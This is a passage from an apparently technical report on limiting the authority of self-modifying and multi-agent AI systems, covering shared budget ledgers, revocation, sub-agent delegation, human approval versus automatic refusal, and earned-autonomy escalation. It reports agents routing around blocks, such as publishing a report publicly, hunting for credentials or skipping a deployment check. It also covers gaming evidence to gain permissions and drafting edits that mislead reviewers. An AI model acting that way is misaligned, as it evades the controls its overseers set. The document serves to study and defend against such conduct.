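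Suppose the software replaced V2 with V4 in two steps and crashed between them. If it had activated V4 first, both versions would be active with 35 units each and could together spend 70. If it had retired V2 first, the limit would hold, but no version would be left to do the work. Zhu and Wang put both changes into one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. The ledger also places all payments and replacements in a single order, so a payment by V2 either comes before the replacement and counts against V2's share, or comes after it and fails.

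Between approval and activation, V2 could also spend the units promised to V4. The ledger prevents this by reserving those units, and V2 can't make new payments while the reservation lasts. The prototype has no timer to release an abandoned reservation, so a stalled handover could leave V2 idle.

To test the handover, Zhu and Wang killed the program at 16 points while it was writing the new state to disk. The ledger always restarted with exactly one version active, the old one after 12 interruptions and the new one after the other four. The tests used one ledger file on one machine, and a ledger spread over several machines can fail in other ways.

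### Combined permissions, revoked ancestors and self-approval

Budgets are easy to divide because they are numbers, but permissions are harder. Suppose V5 keeps the right to read customer records and V6 keeps the right to send files to outside addresses. As in the previous section, each permission is harmless on its own. Here two different agents hold them, but V5 could pass the records to V6, which could then send them out.

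Zhu and Wang describe each effect as a whole, including its operation, resource, destination and the origin of the data. The monitor allows the effect only if a single active version holds permission for all of it. Zhang and Zhang similarly require every action to rest on a single grant. V6 may then send files, but not files that came from the customer records.

This depends on the monitor having a record of where the data came from. If V5 can pass the text to V6 by an unrecorded route, the file looks like any other. The prototype doesn't deal with this, since it treats each kind of effect as a plain label that only one active version may hold. It also has no procedure for merging two versions, so merging can't be used as an easy way to combine their permissions.

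Now suppose that a person finds a malicious instruction in V3's memory and revokes V3. By then V3 has split, and V6 may sit on a machine that is switched off, with credentials that still look valid. Each version's record carries a mark for itself and for every ancestor. Revoking V3 puts its mark on a permanent list, and the monitor lets V6 act only if

marks(V6) ∩ revoked = ∅.

V6 carries V3's mark, so its next request fails, even if it never received notice of the revocation. Requests from any descendant of V6 would fail too. V7 is unaffected because V3 isn't among its ancestors. Ordinary retirement doesn't disable a version's descendants; if it did, V1's split would have disabled the whole family.

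The list stops new requests, but it can't recall work that an agent has already sent elsewhere. In an example from Zhu and Wang's companion paper, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), an agent leaves a message in a remote queue and a reservation with a provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's credential and confirms that its process has ended, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. To prevent this, the paper adds a barrier at each provider that rejects work under the old grant, and a count of every message in transit. If a provider can't supply the evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't change it to "stopped". In simulations without real providers, three runs with only a cancellation or only a revocation allowed a late effect, while two runs that added the barrier blocked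 it.

In the remaining case, self-approval, a candidate might set up several certifiers under different names and collect approvals from all of them. The ledger records who controls each certifier and requires an approval from one that the change's proposer doesn't control. This rule is sensible, but it relies on declared control and can't detect hidden connections. Two certifiers with different owners might also run the same model and miss the same problems.

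### What the proofs and tests establish

Zhu and Wang prove that the total stays within the grant after any sequence of accepted steps. The proof goes through the kinds of step one at a time:

- A payment of δ raises c by δ and lowers the payer's remainder by δ, so the sum doesn't change.
- A replacement or a split exchanges one version's remainder for shares that add up to no more.
- A revocation only takes authority away.
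- A new grant starts with nothing spent and no other version active.

The inequality holds at the start and no accepted step can break it, so it always holds. A similar argument covers permissions. The result gives a family of versions the kind of guarantee that the non-amplification theorem gives one system. It needs comparable assumptions, including complete mediation and a ledger that no agent can alter, as well as a complete ancestry for every descendant. An unregistered copy that borrowed V5's credentials would gain no extra budget, since the ledger would charge V5, but it could work alongside V5 without being counted.

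Zhu and Wang chose 32 test cases and their correct verdicts in advance. Twenty-four cases each change one of six parts of an agent, such as its code, memory policy or the model it uses. For each part, one change is a harmless rewrite, one narrows the agent's authority, one widens it and one weakens control. The other eight cases cover legitimate replacement and new grants, along with attacks such as copying a budget. The correct verdict is to allow the change in 14 cases and refuse it in 18.

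The prototype ran every case through two interfaces, one that called the ledger directly and one that sent it messages. All 64 replays gave the expected verdict, but they amount to fewer than 64 independent tests because both interfaces use the same ledger and cases. A separately written checker accepted the 64 records and rejected all 28 falsified records, even though the researchers had recomputed the hashes to hide the changes.

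Zhu and Wang compared simplified versions of other rules on the same cases. Refusing every change to an agent's files was right in only 18 of the 32, because it also refused every harmless change. Checking each version against a fixed ceiling was right in 29. The three it got wrong were the copied budget and two failures involving ancestry. Those errors could be more frequent in practice, because the researchers chose the mix of cases, and a system that makes copies all day would encounter the copied budget far more often than once in 32.

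They also connected the ledger to two public systems: OurArk, whose agents pass versions of their software on to descendants, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents edit their own code. In each, the researchers started a modified descendant in a fresh process. The ledger activated it and then refused a request from its predecessor. Both systems also gave the expected verdicts on the 32 cases. But the researchers had written the Darwin Gödel Machine's edit beforehand and applied it with the system's own editing tool. They didn't run the system's open-ended evolution, which needs outside model services and network access.

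The tests show that the prototype follows its protocol for effects registered with the monitor, but not that a deployed population would be safe. No agent in the tests searched for an unregistered route, and the prototype doesn't verify certifiers' identities or assess the evidence behind an approval.

### Sub-agents

A successor takes its parent's place, whereas a sub-agent works for a parent that is still running. Permission to create one is a permission like any other, and Zhang and Zhang insist that it doesn't include permission to pass on everything the parent has. In their notation, a sub-agent's record of authority must satisfy

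L_child ≤ L_parent ⊓ L_subtask.

A sub-agent gets only permissions that its parent has and its subtask needs. If a coding agent creates a sub-agent to summarise failed tests, the sub-agent may read the test results but may not write to the source folder or use the network.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) checks a child agent's authority when the parent delegates to it. The child's purpose, data, operations and destinations must all fall within the parent's, and the number of further delegations allowed must go down, so every chain ends. In its example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts creates a helper to format the summary. The helper may transform the text and send it to the user. If the parent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the software refuses before the helper starts work. Surapani and colleagues also support narrowing authority at each step, but describe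 it as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not as settled practice.

Narrowing each sub-agent's authority doesn't limit their combined budget. The overlap of two budgets is the smaller one, so a parent with 100 calls can create ten sub-agents with 100 calls each if the subtask allows 100. Each satisfies the inequality, but together they can make 1,000 calls. The budget therefore has to be divided among sub-agents, as it does among successors. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, a parent can't give a sub-agent part of its budget and stay active, but it could split into the sub-agent and a new version of itself that keeps the rest.

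Shared budgets already fail in practice. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, from public reports on 21 projects. He warns that the collection can't show how common the problem is. In 11 of the incidents, the cause was a race between sub-agents. Several of them read a shared counter, each found enough left in the budget, and all of them spent it before the counter was updated. When Khan reproduced the race, the total went over the limit in 30 of 30 runs. A counter that lets in one sub-agent at a time stayed within the limit in all 30 runs. So did Khan's own library, in which a program that gives the same budget to two sub-agents won't compile. The locked counter is the simpler fix, but it works only if programmers remember to use the lock.

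Sub-agents can also keep running unnoticed after someone shuts down their supervisor. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this case and recommends passing the stop signal down the chain. With ancestry marks in a ledger, revoking the supervisor would cut off the sub-agents' protected effects even if the signal got lost. The sub-agents would still use computing time until somebody found them.

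### The price of a central ledger

Protected effects now have to wait for the ledger, which handles them one at a time, but the delay is probably tolerable. The external gate in Khan's *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which holds or releases each effect, added about a millisecond per write and could durably record about 12,000 decisions a second on one machine. The system in Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (2026) carries permissions and budgets down a chain of agents and checks each request against earlier ones. On an idle machine, 99% of its checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds. Neither system does all of the ledger's accounting, but a model usually takes seconds to choose an action, so even a much slower check would add relatively little delay.

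A more serious drawback is that the agents get less work done. On AgentDojo, Muruaga's controls lowered the agents' utility score by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

An outage is worse still, because a monitor that can't reach the ledger can't check what a version has left or whether someone has revoked an ancestor. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, missing facts never authorise anything, so every copy loses its protected effects at once. This keeps the limit intact but stops all useful work that depends on those effects. A reply can also get lost after the ledger has approved a payment. The agent may then repeat the request under the same number, and the ledger returns the original receipt without charging twice.

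Tokens that work offline avoid the outage. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons, credentials that a holder can narrow before passing them on but can't widen. An agent can create a weaker credential for a sub-agent without contacting anyone. But a macaroon doesn't record what its copies have spent, so two sub-agents with credentials for 60 units each could spend 120 from a budget of 100. Preventing this again requires a ledger, shared by the services that accept the credentials.

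A compromise is to divide the budget centrally and enforce the shares locally. Once the ledger has given V3 its 40 units, a monitor on V3's machine can count them down without a connection, as long as no other monitor accepts the same share. A disconnected monitor won't receive a revocation until it reconnects. Giving each share a short expiry date limits this delay, and V3 can use at most its own 40 units in the meantime. That may be acceptable for calls to a paid service. For payments to outsiders or the deletion of data, where even one wrong action can do serious harm, it seems better to accept the outage.

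## Refusing at once or asking a person

When the gate classifies a proposal as widening the system's authority, it can refuse the proposal without showing it to anyone, queue it for a person to decide, or refuse it and keep a record for someone to study later. Soni's runtime refuses out-of-scope proposals without showing them to anyone, and queues any change that loosens its policy.

For the coding agent, the choice between refusing at once and asking a person mainly concerns proposal B, which would give the agent write access to the test folder and is within the ceiling. Proposals C and D exceed the ceiling, so a reviewer who approved either would in effect be issuing a new grant.

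Automatic refusal leaves the system's authority unchanged, whether or not anyone later reads the record of the refusal. If the proposal instead waits in a queue for a person to decide, it can still be approved, so the outcome depends on how carefully that person reads it.

### How carefully people read

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%.

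A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably routine and a careful reader would approve them too. To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, a model that judges each command in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it let through.

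Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. The fall within sessions is better evidence of fatigue, since the setting didn't change. But even early in a session, the testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

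Reviewers may also not know what a system needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with 205 participants in the United States in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. Participants trained an imaginary personal assistant by answering 20 questions about sharing their data with tools such as a travel-booking service. In five questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need. The researchers had first asked participants about their privacy concerns, and every permission question carried a warning, so participants were probably more alert than usual.

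Even so, 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once, and only 3.0% never shared anything unnecessary. Participants shared unneeded data 78.2% of the time when they mistook it for necessary data, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it was unneeded. They also withheld Social Security numbers in about 46% of the cases where a task required them.

These were hypothetical choices about personal data, but a person who reviews an agent's proposals faces the same difficulty. To judge whether the coding agent needs to write to the test folder, the reviewer has to understand the repair the agent is attempting. The agent has usually studied the repair more closely than the reviewer has, and it also writes the explanation the reviewer reads.

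Wu and colleagues suggest predicting each user's decisions instead of asking every time. Their model matched users' choices 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time for its high-confidence predictions. This could spare people many questions about ordinary data, but it is a poor way to approve wider authority because a model that copies people's choices will also copy their mistakes.

### Persuasion and overload

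A proposal can mislead a reviewer without containing a false statement. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, give an example from dataspaces, where organisations exchange data under machine-readable agreements. An agent drafts a policy, a person approves it, and it takes effect when published. In their sample agreement, the recipient of a shipment belongs to a class of protected fields. An edit that moves the recipient into the class of public trade facts looks like a label correction and leaves the policy's text unchanged. But of the 344,512 requests they tested, the edit allows 80 that the policy previously refused. A classifier that compared only the policy's text passed all six edits of this kind.

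Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier to guard against persuasion. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool outputs, the classifier became worse at catching agents that had exceeded their instructions. Human reviewers can't easily do without the explanations, because they often need them to understand the change.

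Lee and Lee assume that approvers are honest but have limited attention. If drafts arrive faster than approvers can read them, approval becomes a formality, and the agent writing the drafts decides in practice what takes effect, even though it can't publish them itself. Similarly, if a reviewer approves every change a self-modifying system proposes, the system is in practice setting its own permissions.

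They propose several defences. Two people review each change that a program has flagged as widening, and each approver may handle only a fixed number of flagged changes in a given period. The rest wait, and everyone can see the length of the queue, so overload becomes visible. If r changes arrive for review in each period, and K approvers can each review C of them, the approvers keep up only if

r ≤ K × C.

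In Lee and Lee's simulations, each approver could review 20 changes per period. When each participant sent one draft every five periods, three approvers kept up with 200 participants but fell behind with 500. Across the rates they tried, their stricter classifier required one approver for every 20 to 138 participants. An attacker could also fill the queue with harmless requests, so Lee and Lee limit how many drafts each participant may submit. In a simulated flood, approvers reviewed 7,116 of the other participants' drafts with this limit and 3,340 without it.

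The staffing figures depend on an artificial set of drafts, most of which were attacks, so a real workload could need far fewer reviewers. Lee and Lee also counted a flagged change as sent for review without measuring whether reviewers would catch it, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that many wouldn't.

If a system refuses a request before anyone reviews it, the agent can't persuade a reviewer to approve it, and reviewers aren't overloaded. The agent also gains nothing by rewording a request that can never succeed. Anthropic takes this approach with what it calls "hard denies". For example, its classifier is supposed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

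For other blocked commands, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic intends this to protect against an agent that keeps trying to get commands through, but it also puts that agent's requests before users, who by Anthropic's own figures catch far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier does. A user might read more carefully after a run of blocks, though the experiment didn't test this. When no user is present, the software ends the process instead. Ending the process would be the better model for a gate, which could stop accepting proposals until the owner has read the log.

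### What refusal costs

Refusing every increase in authority also blocks harmless and necessary changes, such as the email access that Progent's assistant needed. Anthropic's classifier interferes much less, having blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. But it checks whether a command is dangerous or unauthorised, so its low rate doesn't apply to a gate that refuses every increase.

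Careful people can do better than an automatic check. In 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%, usually because it wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic warns that the classifier may be worse than careful human review of every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some may reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because it is unsafe, but they have evidently read it. Proposals to widen authority could get the same attention if they were rare and each made clear what it would allow.

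If the gate refuses silently, the owner also doesn't learn what the system needs. For example, the coding agent might ask ten times for write access to the test folder because the tests are out of date. A log solves most of this problem, and it can group repeated requests so that ten of them take up one line in a weekly summary. The owner can read the log late without any risk, because none of the changes has taken effect.

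A harder problem is that a blocked agent may try another route. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic also describes an agent that couldn't log in to a service and began searching the computer for other credentials, and another that, after its deployment failed a check, tried again with an option that skipped the check. These cases show that an agent can look for another route without hostile intent, but not how often this happens, because Anthropic chose them to illustrate what its classifier blocks.

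This objection mainly supports complete mediation, since the other routes exist whether or not the gate refuses anything. The wording of a refusal may also help. When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer method without working around the block.

People look for ways around controls too. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and 48% of users had rules broad enough to permit practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. People who tire of reviewing requests can therefore give away much more authority than they would through one careless approval. Strict refusal could have a similar effect if owners respond by setting a ceiling far above what the job requires.

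### AllPath with and without a human gate

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compares human approval with automatic acceptance in one deployed system, a trading agent of the same name. The agent has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which follows real market prices without using real money. It also keeps a "shadow" account, which mirrors the real holdings of its operator, first author Tian Zhang, but never sends an order.

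Each strategy is a file with four parts: the reason for holding a stock, the rules for buying and selling it, an authorisation level and a status. When a rule's condition is met, the authorisation level determines whether the system only notifies Zhang, waits for approval or trades by itself. The status determines whether the system watches the strategy.

Every night, a Claude model reviews the day and may propose revisions to these files. It has no tool for placing orders or approving anything. The software applies a revision only if it passes three checks:

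- The current file is identical, byte for byte, to the one the agent worked from.
- The version number goes up.
- Only the reasons and rules have changed.

The agent can therefore tighten a stop-loss, a rule that sells a stock when its price falls too far, but it can't give itself permission to trade automatically.

#### Six proposals under human review

From 11 to 27 August, every revision from the nightly review needed Zhang's approval. The agent proposed six, and Zhang approved four. The first corrected an error in the strategy for the chip company Nvidia. The strategy was supposed to stop buying once the stock reached a certain share of the portfolio. Its rules gave that share as a percentage, with limits such as "below 12", but the software measured it as a decimal, where the whole portfolio is 1, so the limits never restricted buying. The agent replaced them with 0.16 and 0.2 and removed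 a rule for buying into a rising price. Both edits restrict buying, so a gate that compared authority could probably have accepted them without asking a person.

Zhang rejected two proposals that had passed every automatic check. In both cases, the price of a chip stock had risen well above the levels at which the strategy would buy more, and the agent proposed buying near the current price. One proposal would also have raised the limits on how much of the stock to hold. The agent gave coherent reasons, but Zhang believed that chip stocks move in cycles and that it was better to wait for prices to fall. That belief didn't appear in the proposals or in any of the checks. Zhang wrote this explanation on 12 September, about two weeks after the later rejection, so it may leave out something that mattered at the time.

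Comparing permissions could not have supplied Zhang's view of the market. However, if a strategy trades automatically, a higher holding limit widens its authority by letting it buy more without approval, even though the field named "authorisation" stays the same. AllPath separately caps the value of each order and the number of trades a day. The agent can't change these caps, but it can still gain authority within them by editing rules.

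#### Five weeks without approval

From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, revisions from the nightly review took effect without human approval if they passed the checks. The agent made 56 revisions. The checks rejected none, and each took effect within about two minutes. Under human review, the median wait had been 8.8 hours and the longest, over a weekend, 80.7 hours. A circuit breaker would have restored human approval after a large enough loss, but it never tripped.

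The 56 revisions added 19 rules, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. The largest group of removed rules came from a single night, when the agent changed four strategies at once, adding a rule for selling off options to each. Zhang deleted all four rules about a week later. The paper describes this as delayed oversight. A deletion doesn't prove that a rule was bad, since Zhang may have been reorganising the strategy. But each deleted rule had been in force until then without a person's approval. A week's delay in reviewing a log of refusals would matter much less, because the refused changes would not have taken effect.

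Throughout this period, the 57 revisions that came out of Zhang's conversations with the agent still needed approval. Zhang approved 53 and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three. The approval rate for the 54 that Zhang decided was 98%, about the same as for Claude Code's prompts. But many of these proposals may have started as Zhang's own requests, in which case the high rate isn't a sign of inattention.

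#### The costs of waiting and of freezing

A queue also creates problems. During development, a reviewer found that approving an old proposal could undo a newer one that had tightened a stop-loss. AllPath now compares each waiting proposal with the current file when displaying it and again when applying it. Even a short wait can matter for trades. The agent noted that approvals took roughly 20 to 120 minutes and that prices moved in the meantime. One sale intended for above $1,050 a share went through at $1,038.

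Freezing a field can also block useful changes. For several days, all four live strategies had the status "draft", so the system wasn't watching them and their stop-losses were off. Every page displayed them as normal until Zhang noticed. The freeze blocks status changes in both directions, so the agent couldn't have turned monitoring on through a revision even if it had spotted the problem.

AllPath had one operator, who was also one of the paper's two authors, and no real money was at stake. The two periods were consecutive and had different market conditions, and Zhang and Li don't claim that either arrangement was safer. The case shows that a person can reject a proposal for a reason that no check covers. It can't show how often an agent would ask for more authority, because AllPath's revisions aren't allowed to change the authorisation level.

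### Browser extensions that ask for more

Browser extensions, small programs that add features to a browser, normally update themselves, and an update may request more permissions. Google's *Permission warning guidelines* explain that if an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. When Vipul (2017) asked developers about this behaviour in *Chrome is disabling the extension after update*, Devlin Cronin replied that it was for security and privacy, to keep extensions from gaining permissions silently.

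In Firefox, a user who declines an extension's new permissions keeps the previous version, which still works, according to Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions*. This is a better model for a gate than Chrome's, where users have to accept the new permissions or lose the extension, which gives them a reason to accept that has nothing to do with safety. The developer may also be the one reassuring them. When Chrome disabled 1Password's extension over a new permission, the password manager's developer told users that the request was "genuine and safe to approve". That may well have been true, but a dishonest developer would tell users the same thing.

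Suspension can cause developers to lose many users. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes losing those users within a few days, compared with a usual loss of about 700 a day. Maddock only wanted to allow pop-ups on one website, but the permission also covered location, microphone and camera settings. He then made the permission optional, so that the extension would ask for it only when needed. He suspected that many of the lost users had stopped using the extension long before.

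In that case, the penalty led a developer to request less. It can also encourage developers to request too much at the start, when an extra permission won't interrupt existing users. Google tells them not to "future proof" their extensions by asking for access they don't yet need. The owner of a self-modifying system may likewise be tempted to grant it broad authority at the start, to avoid later refusals.

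The browsers' experience also shows that inaccurate comparisons make users review harmless changes. Palant (2017) changed an extension to run on 193 Google domains instead of on every website. Firefox asked users to approve "new permissions", although the change had narrowed the extension's access. bennettcyphers reported a similar fault with Privacy Badger, an extension that blocks trackers. Firefox asked users to approve access to twitter.com when the extension already had access to every site. Both updates would have passed a test of whether the old permissions covered the new ones.

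An unwelcome refusal can still be correct. In *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, Idrees (2025) complained that Chrome had disabled an extension after a small bug fix that, Idrees said, requested no new permissions. Oliver Dunk, who answers developers' questions about Chrome extensions, pointed out that the release had added access to an address on the user's own computer, which widened the extension's permissions without the developer noticing.

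Chrome asks users fewer questions by allowing minor permission increases automatically. Dunk explains in *Manifest 3 Permissions on Update* (Flo, 2023) that Chrome disables an extension only when a change has a non-trivial impact on what the extension can do, and that the logic for deciding this is complex. This exception would be riskier for a self-modifying system, because the system could learn which increases are allowed without a question and combine them.

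### Choosing by reversibility, certainty and volume

The gate should immediately refuse and log any proposal that exceeds the ceiling. For a proposal within the ceiling, the choice between refusing at once and asking a person depends on whether the owner could undo the effects of the new authority, how much uncertainty remains in the gate's assessment of what the change allows, and how many such proposals arrive.

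Whether a change is reversible depends on what the system might do with the new authority, because revoking a permission doesn't undo its use. The owner can restore a damaged test file from an earlier version, but can't recall a payment or a leaked password. If the gate can't determine what a change allows, it should treat the effects as reversible only when a sandbox prevents irreversible ones.

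Volume is low if reviewers can read every proposal carefully, which is Lee and Lee's condition r ≤ K × C. Neither Lee and Lee nor Anthropic measured C, the number of permission changes one person can review well. The testers' refusal rate fell to about 5% after 50 prompts, so C should probably be far below 50 a session.

The gate would send Proposal B to a person as long as such requests are rare. A solver can determine exactly which files the proposal opens, and the repository's history makes damage to them reversible. Without a sandbox, Proposal E's effects are uncertain and irreversible, so the gate should refuse it and log the refusal.

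The table applies to proposals within the ceiling. It is a judgement based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a whole. In every row, the old version keeps running while people decide.

| Can the owner undo the effects? | Is the classification certain? | Volume | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Low | Queue for one person |
| Yes | Yes | High | Refuse and log; a person reads grouped requests later |
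| Yes | No | Low | Queue for one person, with the reason for the uncertainty |
| Yes | No | High | Refuse and log; a person checks a sample for false refusals |
| No | Yes | Low | Queue for two people |
| No | Yes | High | Refuse and log; two people consider only the most frequent requests |
| No | No | Low | Refuse and log; an engineer investigates what the change allows |
| No | No | High | Refuse unseen; keep the record for audits |

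## Raising the limit with human sign-off

An owner who reads the log of refusals may decide that a refused request was justified. Suppose the coding agent has asked ten times for 200 paid calls a day (proposal C), and its repairs do need them. The grant's ceiling is 150, so the gate will keep refusing until a person raises it.

Under the existing grant, a person can approve an increase that stays below the ceiling, such as write access to the test folder in proposal B, because the owner already accepted that authority. An increase above the ceiling needs a new grant, because the monitor's clamp would otherwise cut it back to the old ceiling. If the agent has split into several versions, the new grant must wait until none of them is active under the old one.

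### What a valid sign-off contains

Lee and Lee designed an approval procedure for agents that draft data-sharing policies. The publishing interface accepts a draft only with an approval, a digital record that a separate service issues after a person agrees to the draft. The agent can't contact that service. Each approval contains a hash of the exact draft, works only once and expires soon after it is issued. The service logs each approval with the approver's name.

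For the coding agent, the owner's sign-off on a higher allowance might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Paid calls rise from 100 to 200 a day, and the ceiling from 150 to 200 |
| Versions | Hashes of the present grant and of the new one |
| Approver | The owner, using an account that the agent can't reach |
| Validity | One use, within the next hour |
| Evidence | Invoices from the paid service and the owner's own trial on 30 old bugs |
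| Record | A log that the agent can't write to |

The owner, not the agent, starts this process. If every refusal automatically produced a request for approval, a refusal would only move the proposal to another queue. Lee and Lee prove a modest result about their version of this separation, which is that nothing the agent does by itself changes what anyone is permitted to do. This holds because the agent has no publishing action, and publishing requires an approval that no sequence of the agent's actions can produce. Agreements also use the policy that the data's provider has stored, whatever text the other party sends.

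But the agent still writes what the approver reads, and Lee and Lee consider this the larger part of the problem. They prepared 90 edits for a test, 75 of which would have changed permissions or duties if an approver had approved every edit.

The hashes tie the sign-off to one change. If someone changed 200 calls to 2,000 after the owner agreed, the hash of the new grant would no longer match and the change would fail. The hash of the present grant prevents an error AllPath's developers found, in which approving an old proposal could undo a newer restriction. But a hash can't guarantee that the owner understood the change. Lee and Lee point out that the text on a reviewer's screen can differ from what the software reads, for example because it contains invisible characters. It is therefore safer to show the owner both the text and what the change would do, for example with a solver's list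 of newly permitted requests.

A sign-off that can be used more than once is dangerous even if the original decision was sound. Suppose the owner approves an increase from 100 calls to 200, then later cuts the allowance back to 100. Anyone who could resubmit the old approval could restore the higher limit. The permission also needs its own expiry time, separate from the approval's. For example, an approval that must be used within an hour might create a permission that lasts a month.

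The evidence matters most when the agent makes a plausible case. An agent can mislead the owner without being dishonest. In Lee and Lee's setting, the drafting agent reads the database it describes, and an attacker can hide an instruction in a column name. The coding agent faces a similar risk because it reads bug reports from strangers. The owner should therefore have some evidence that the agent neither produced nor selected. Here, the owner can check the invoices to see how many calls the agent makes, and the trial to see whether extra calls lead to more repairs.

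### Earned autonomy

Human sign-off on every increase takes time, and many organisations instead give an agent more authority after it performs well, a practice called earned autonomy. Zhang and Zhang cite several industry frameworks that recommend it. Their own model allows it below the ceiling, where any change other than a reduction requires evidence, such as passed tests or a low error rate.

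The agent's own work produces most of this evidence. An attacker who controls the agent can make it behave well for as long as the rule requires, then use the new authority. Zhang and Zhang conclude that if the agent can produce all the evidence itself, the ceiling is the only security bound, no matter how little authority is active today.

### The escalation closure

The escalation closure is the set of permission levels that an agent might reach by producing the evidence for each one in turn. A ladder of three levels shows how it works:

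- L₁: the agent may edit source files and run tests.
- L₂: it may also merge its edits into the team's shared code.
- L₃: it may also release the software to customers.

The agent starts at L₁ and the ceiling is L₃. It moves up to L₂ after 20 passed test runs in a row, and to L₃ after merging 20 edits without breaking a test.

Zhang and Zhang define the closure U as the smallest set of levels that meets three conditions:

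1. U contains the starting level and nothing above the ceiling.
2. If U contains a level, it also contains every narrower one.
3. If an agent that holds only levels in U could produce evidence that justifies a level L*, then U also contains L*, clamped to the ceiling.

At L₁ the agent can run tests, so it can get 20 passes by correcting the spelling in 20 comments. U therefore contains L₂. At L₂ it can merge 20 more edits of the same kind, so U also contains L₃. The closure is {L₁, L₂, L₃}, so the owner has to plan for an agent that releases software to customers, even if it is at L₁ now. The third condition is met if any behaviour open to the agent would produce the evidence, however unlikely that behaviour is.

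Suppose L₃ instead requires a signed report from an outside evaluator, who tests the agent on tasks it has never encountered. The agent can still reach L₂ by itself, but nothing it can do at L₁ or L₂ produces the signature, so the closure is {L₁, L₂}. If the monitor meets the assumptions behind the non-amplification theorem, even an agent under an attacker's control can't release anything until the evaluator signs.

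This works only if every route to L₃ requires the signature. If the grant also allowed L₃ after 200 clean merges, L₃ would be back in the closure. The evaluator's decision must also be outside the agent's control in practice. If the evaluator reads only the agent's own logs before signing, the agent has a way to earn the signature by itself.

Other conditions that Zhang and Zhang suggest are a person's countersignature, a test that the agent can't run on itself, and a calendar date. The date seems the weakest, because it only delays the increase, however the agent behaves.

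The closure can include more than an agent could obtain. For example, a grant might give one permission if the agent's first test run passes and another if it fails. The closure contains both, although the agent can get only one. No program can calculate the closure in general, just as none can calculate authority exactly. The ceiling doesn't require this calculation, so it remains the guarantee to rely on. The closure still helps an owner judge whether a promotion rule adds any security or only convenience.

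Some systems that expand an agent's authority in stages set no upper limit, so an agent with a good enough record eventually works without supervision or any remaining limit. Zhang and Zhang prove that if the agent can produce the evidence for every stage, the system guarantees no more on its first day than it does at the highest stage. Their model therefore allows only a new grant of authority to raise the limit.

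### Why authority drifts upward

Evidence accumulates and doesn't expire by itself. Once the coding agent has merged 20 edits without breaking a test, its software can keep requesting the highest level it has ever justified. The agent can step down but has no reason to, so over a long session its authority rises to L₃ and stays there, and the ladder no longer has any effect.

Under Zhang and Zhang's remedy, the monitor withdraws any permission that the agent hasn't used within a set number of actions, or since the task last changed phase. Nobody has to approve the withdrawal, because it only narrows authority.

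Suppose the agent releases software once every 200 actions, regains the permission just before each release, and loses it after ten more actions without another. The permission is then active for about 11 actions in every 200. During the other 189, a mistaken command can't release anything.

Letting a permission lapse doesn't improve the worst case. An attacker who controls the agent can repeat the behaviour that earned the permission, or make a trivial release every few actions so that the permission never lapses. The closure stays the same because it depends on what evidence the agent could produce, and the agent can produce the same evidence again. A lapse is more effective if each grant requires a fresh signature from the evaluator, since the agent can't then renew the permission alone.

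### What earned autonomy is good for

These points weaken the case for earned autonomy as a defence against attackers, but most of an agent's failures are probably ordinary mistakes. An agent that holds L₁ for most of the day can do less damage by accident than one that always holds L₃. The owner also gets fewer approval requests, which matters because people quickly stop reading them. The record of which level was active when also helps anyone who later investigates a fault.

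Even a wrong or forged test score can raise the agent's authority only to the ceiling, which the owner has already accepted. Zhang and Zhang note that an agent's skill in a programming language doesn't show whether it can resist a malicious instruction hidden in its input. A good test record therefore doesn't protect against attack, but it may be a reasonable basis for deciding whether to let the agent merge its own edits this week.

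It is unknown whether an agent's record is a good basis for raising its limit. Zhang and Zhang have no measurements of which signals predict careful use of authority, or of how quickly unused permissions should lapse. The record also has a gap, because an agent that has never been able to release software can't have shown that it does so safely.

The greater danger may be that a low starting level makes a high ceiling look acceptable. An owner who would never give a new agent L₃ outright might agree to let it reach L₃ in steps. If the agent can produce the evidence for each step, the worst case is the same for both decisions.

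### Pre-approved changes to medical devices

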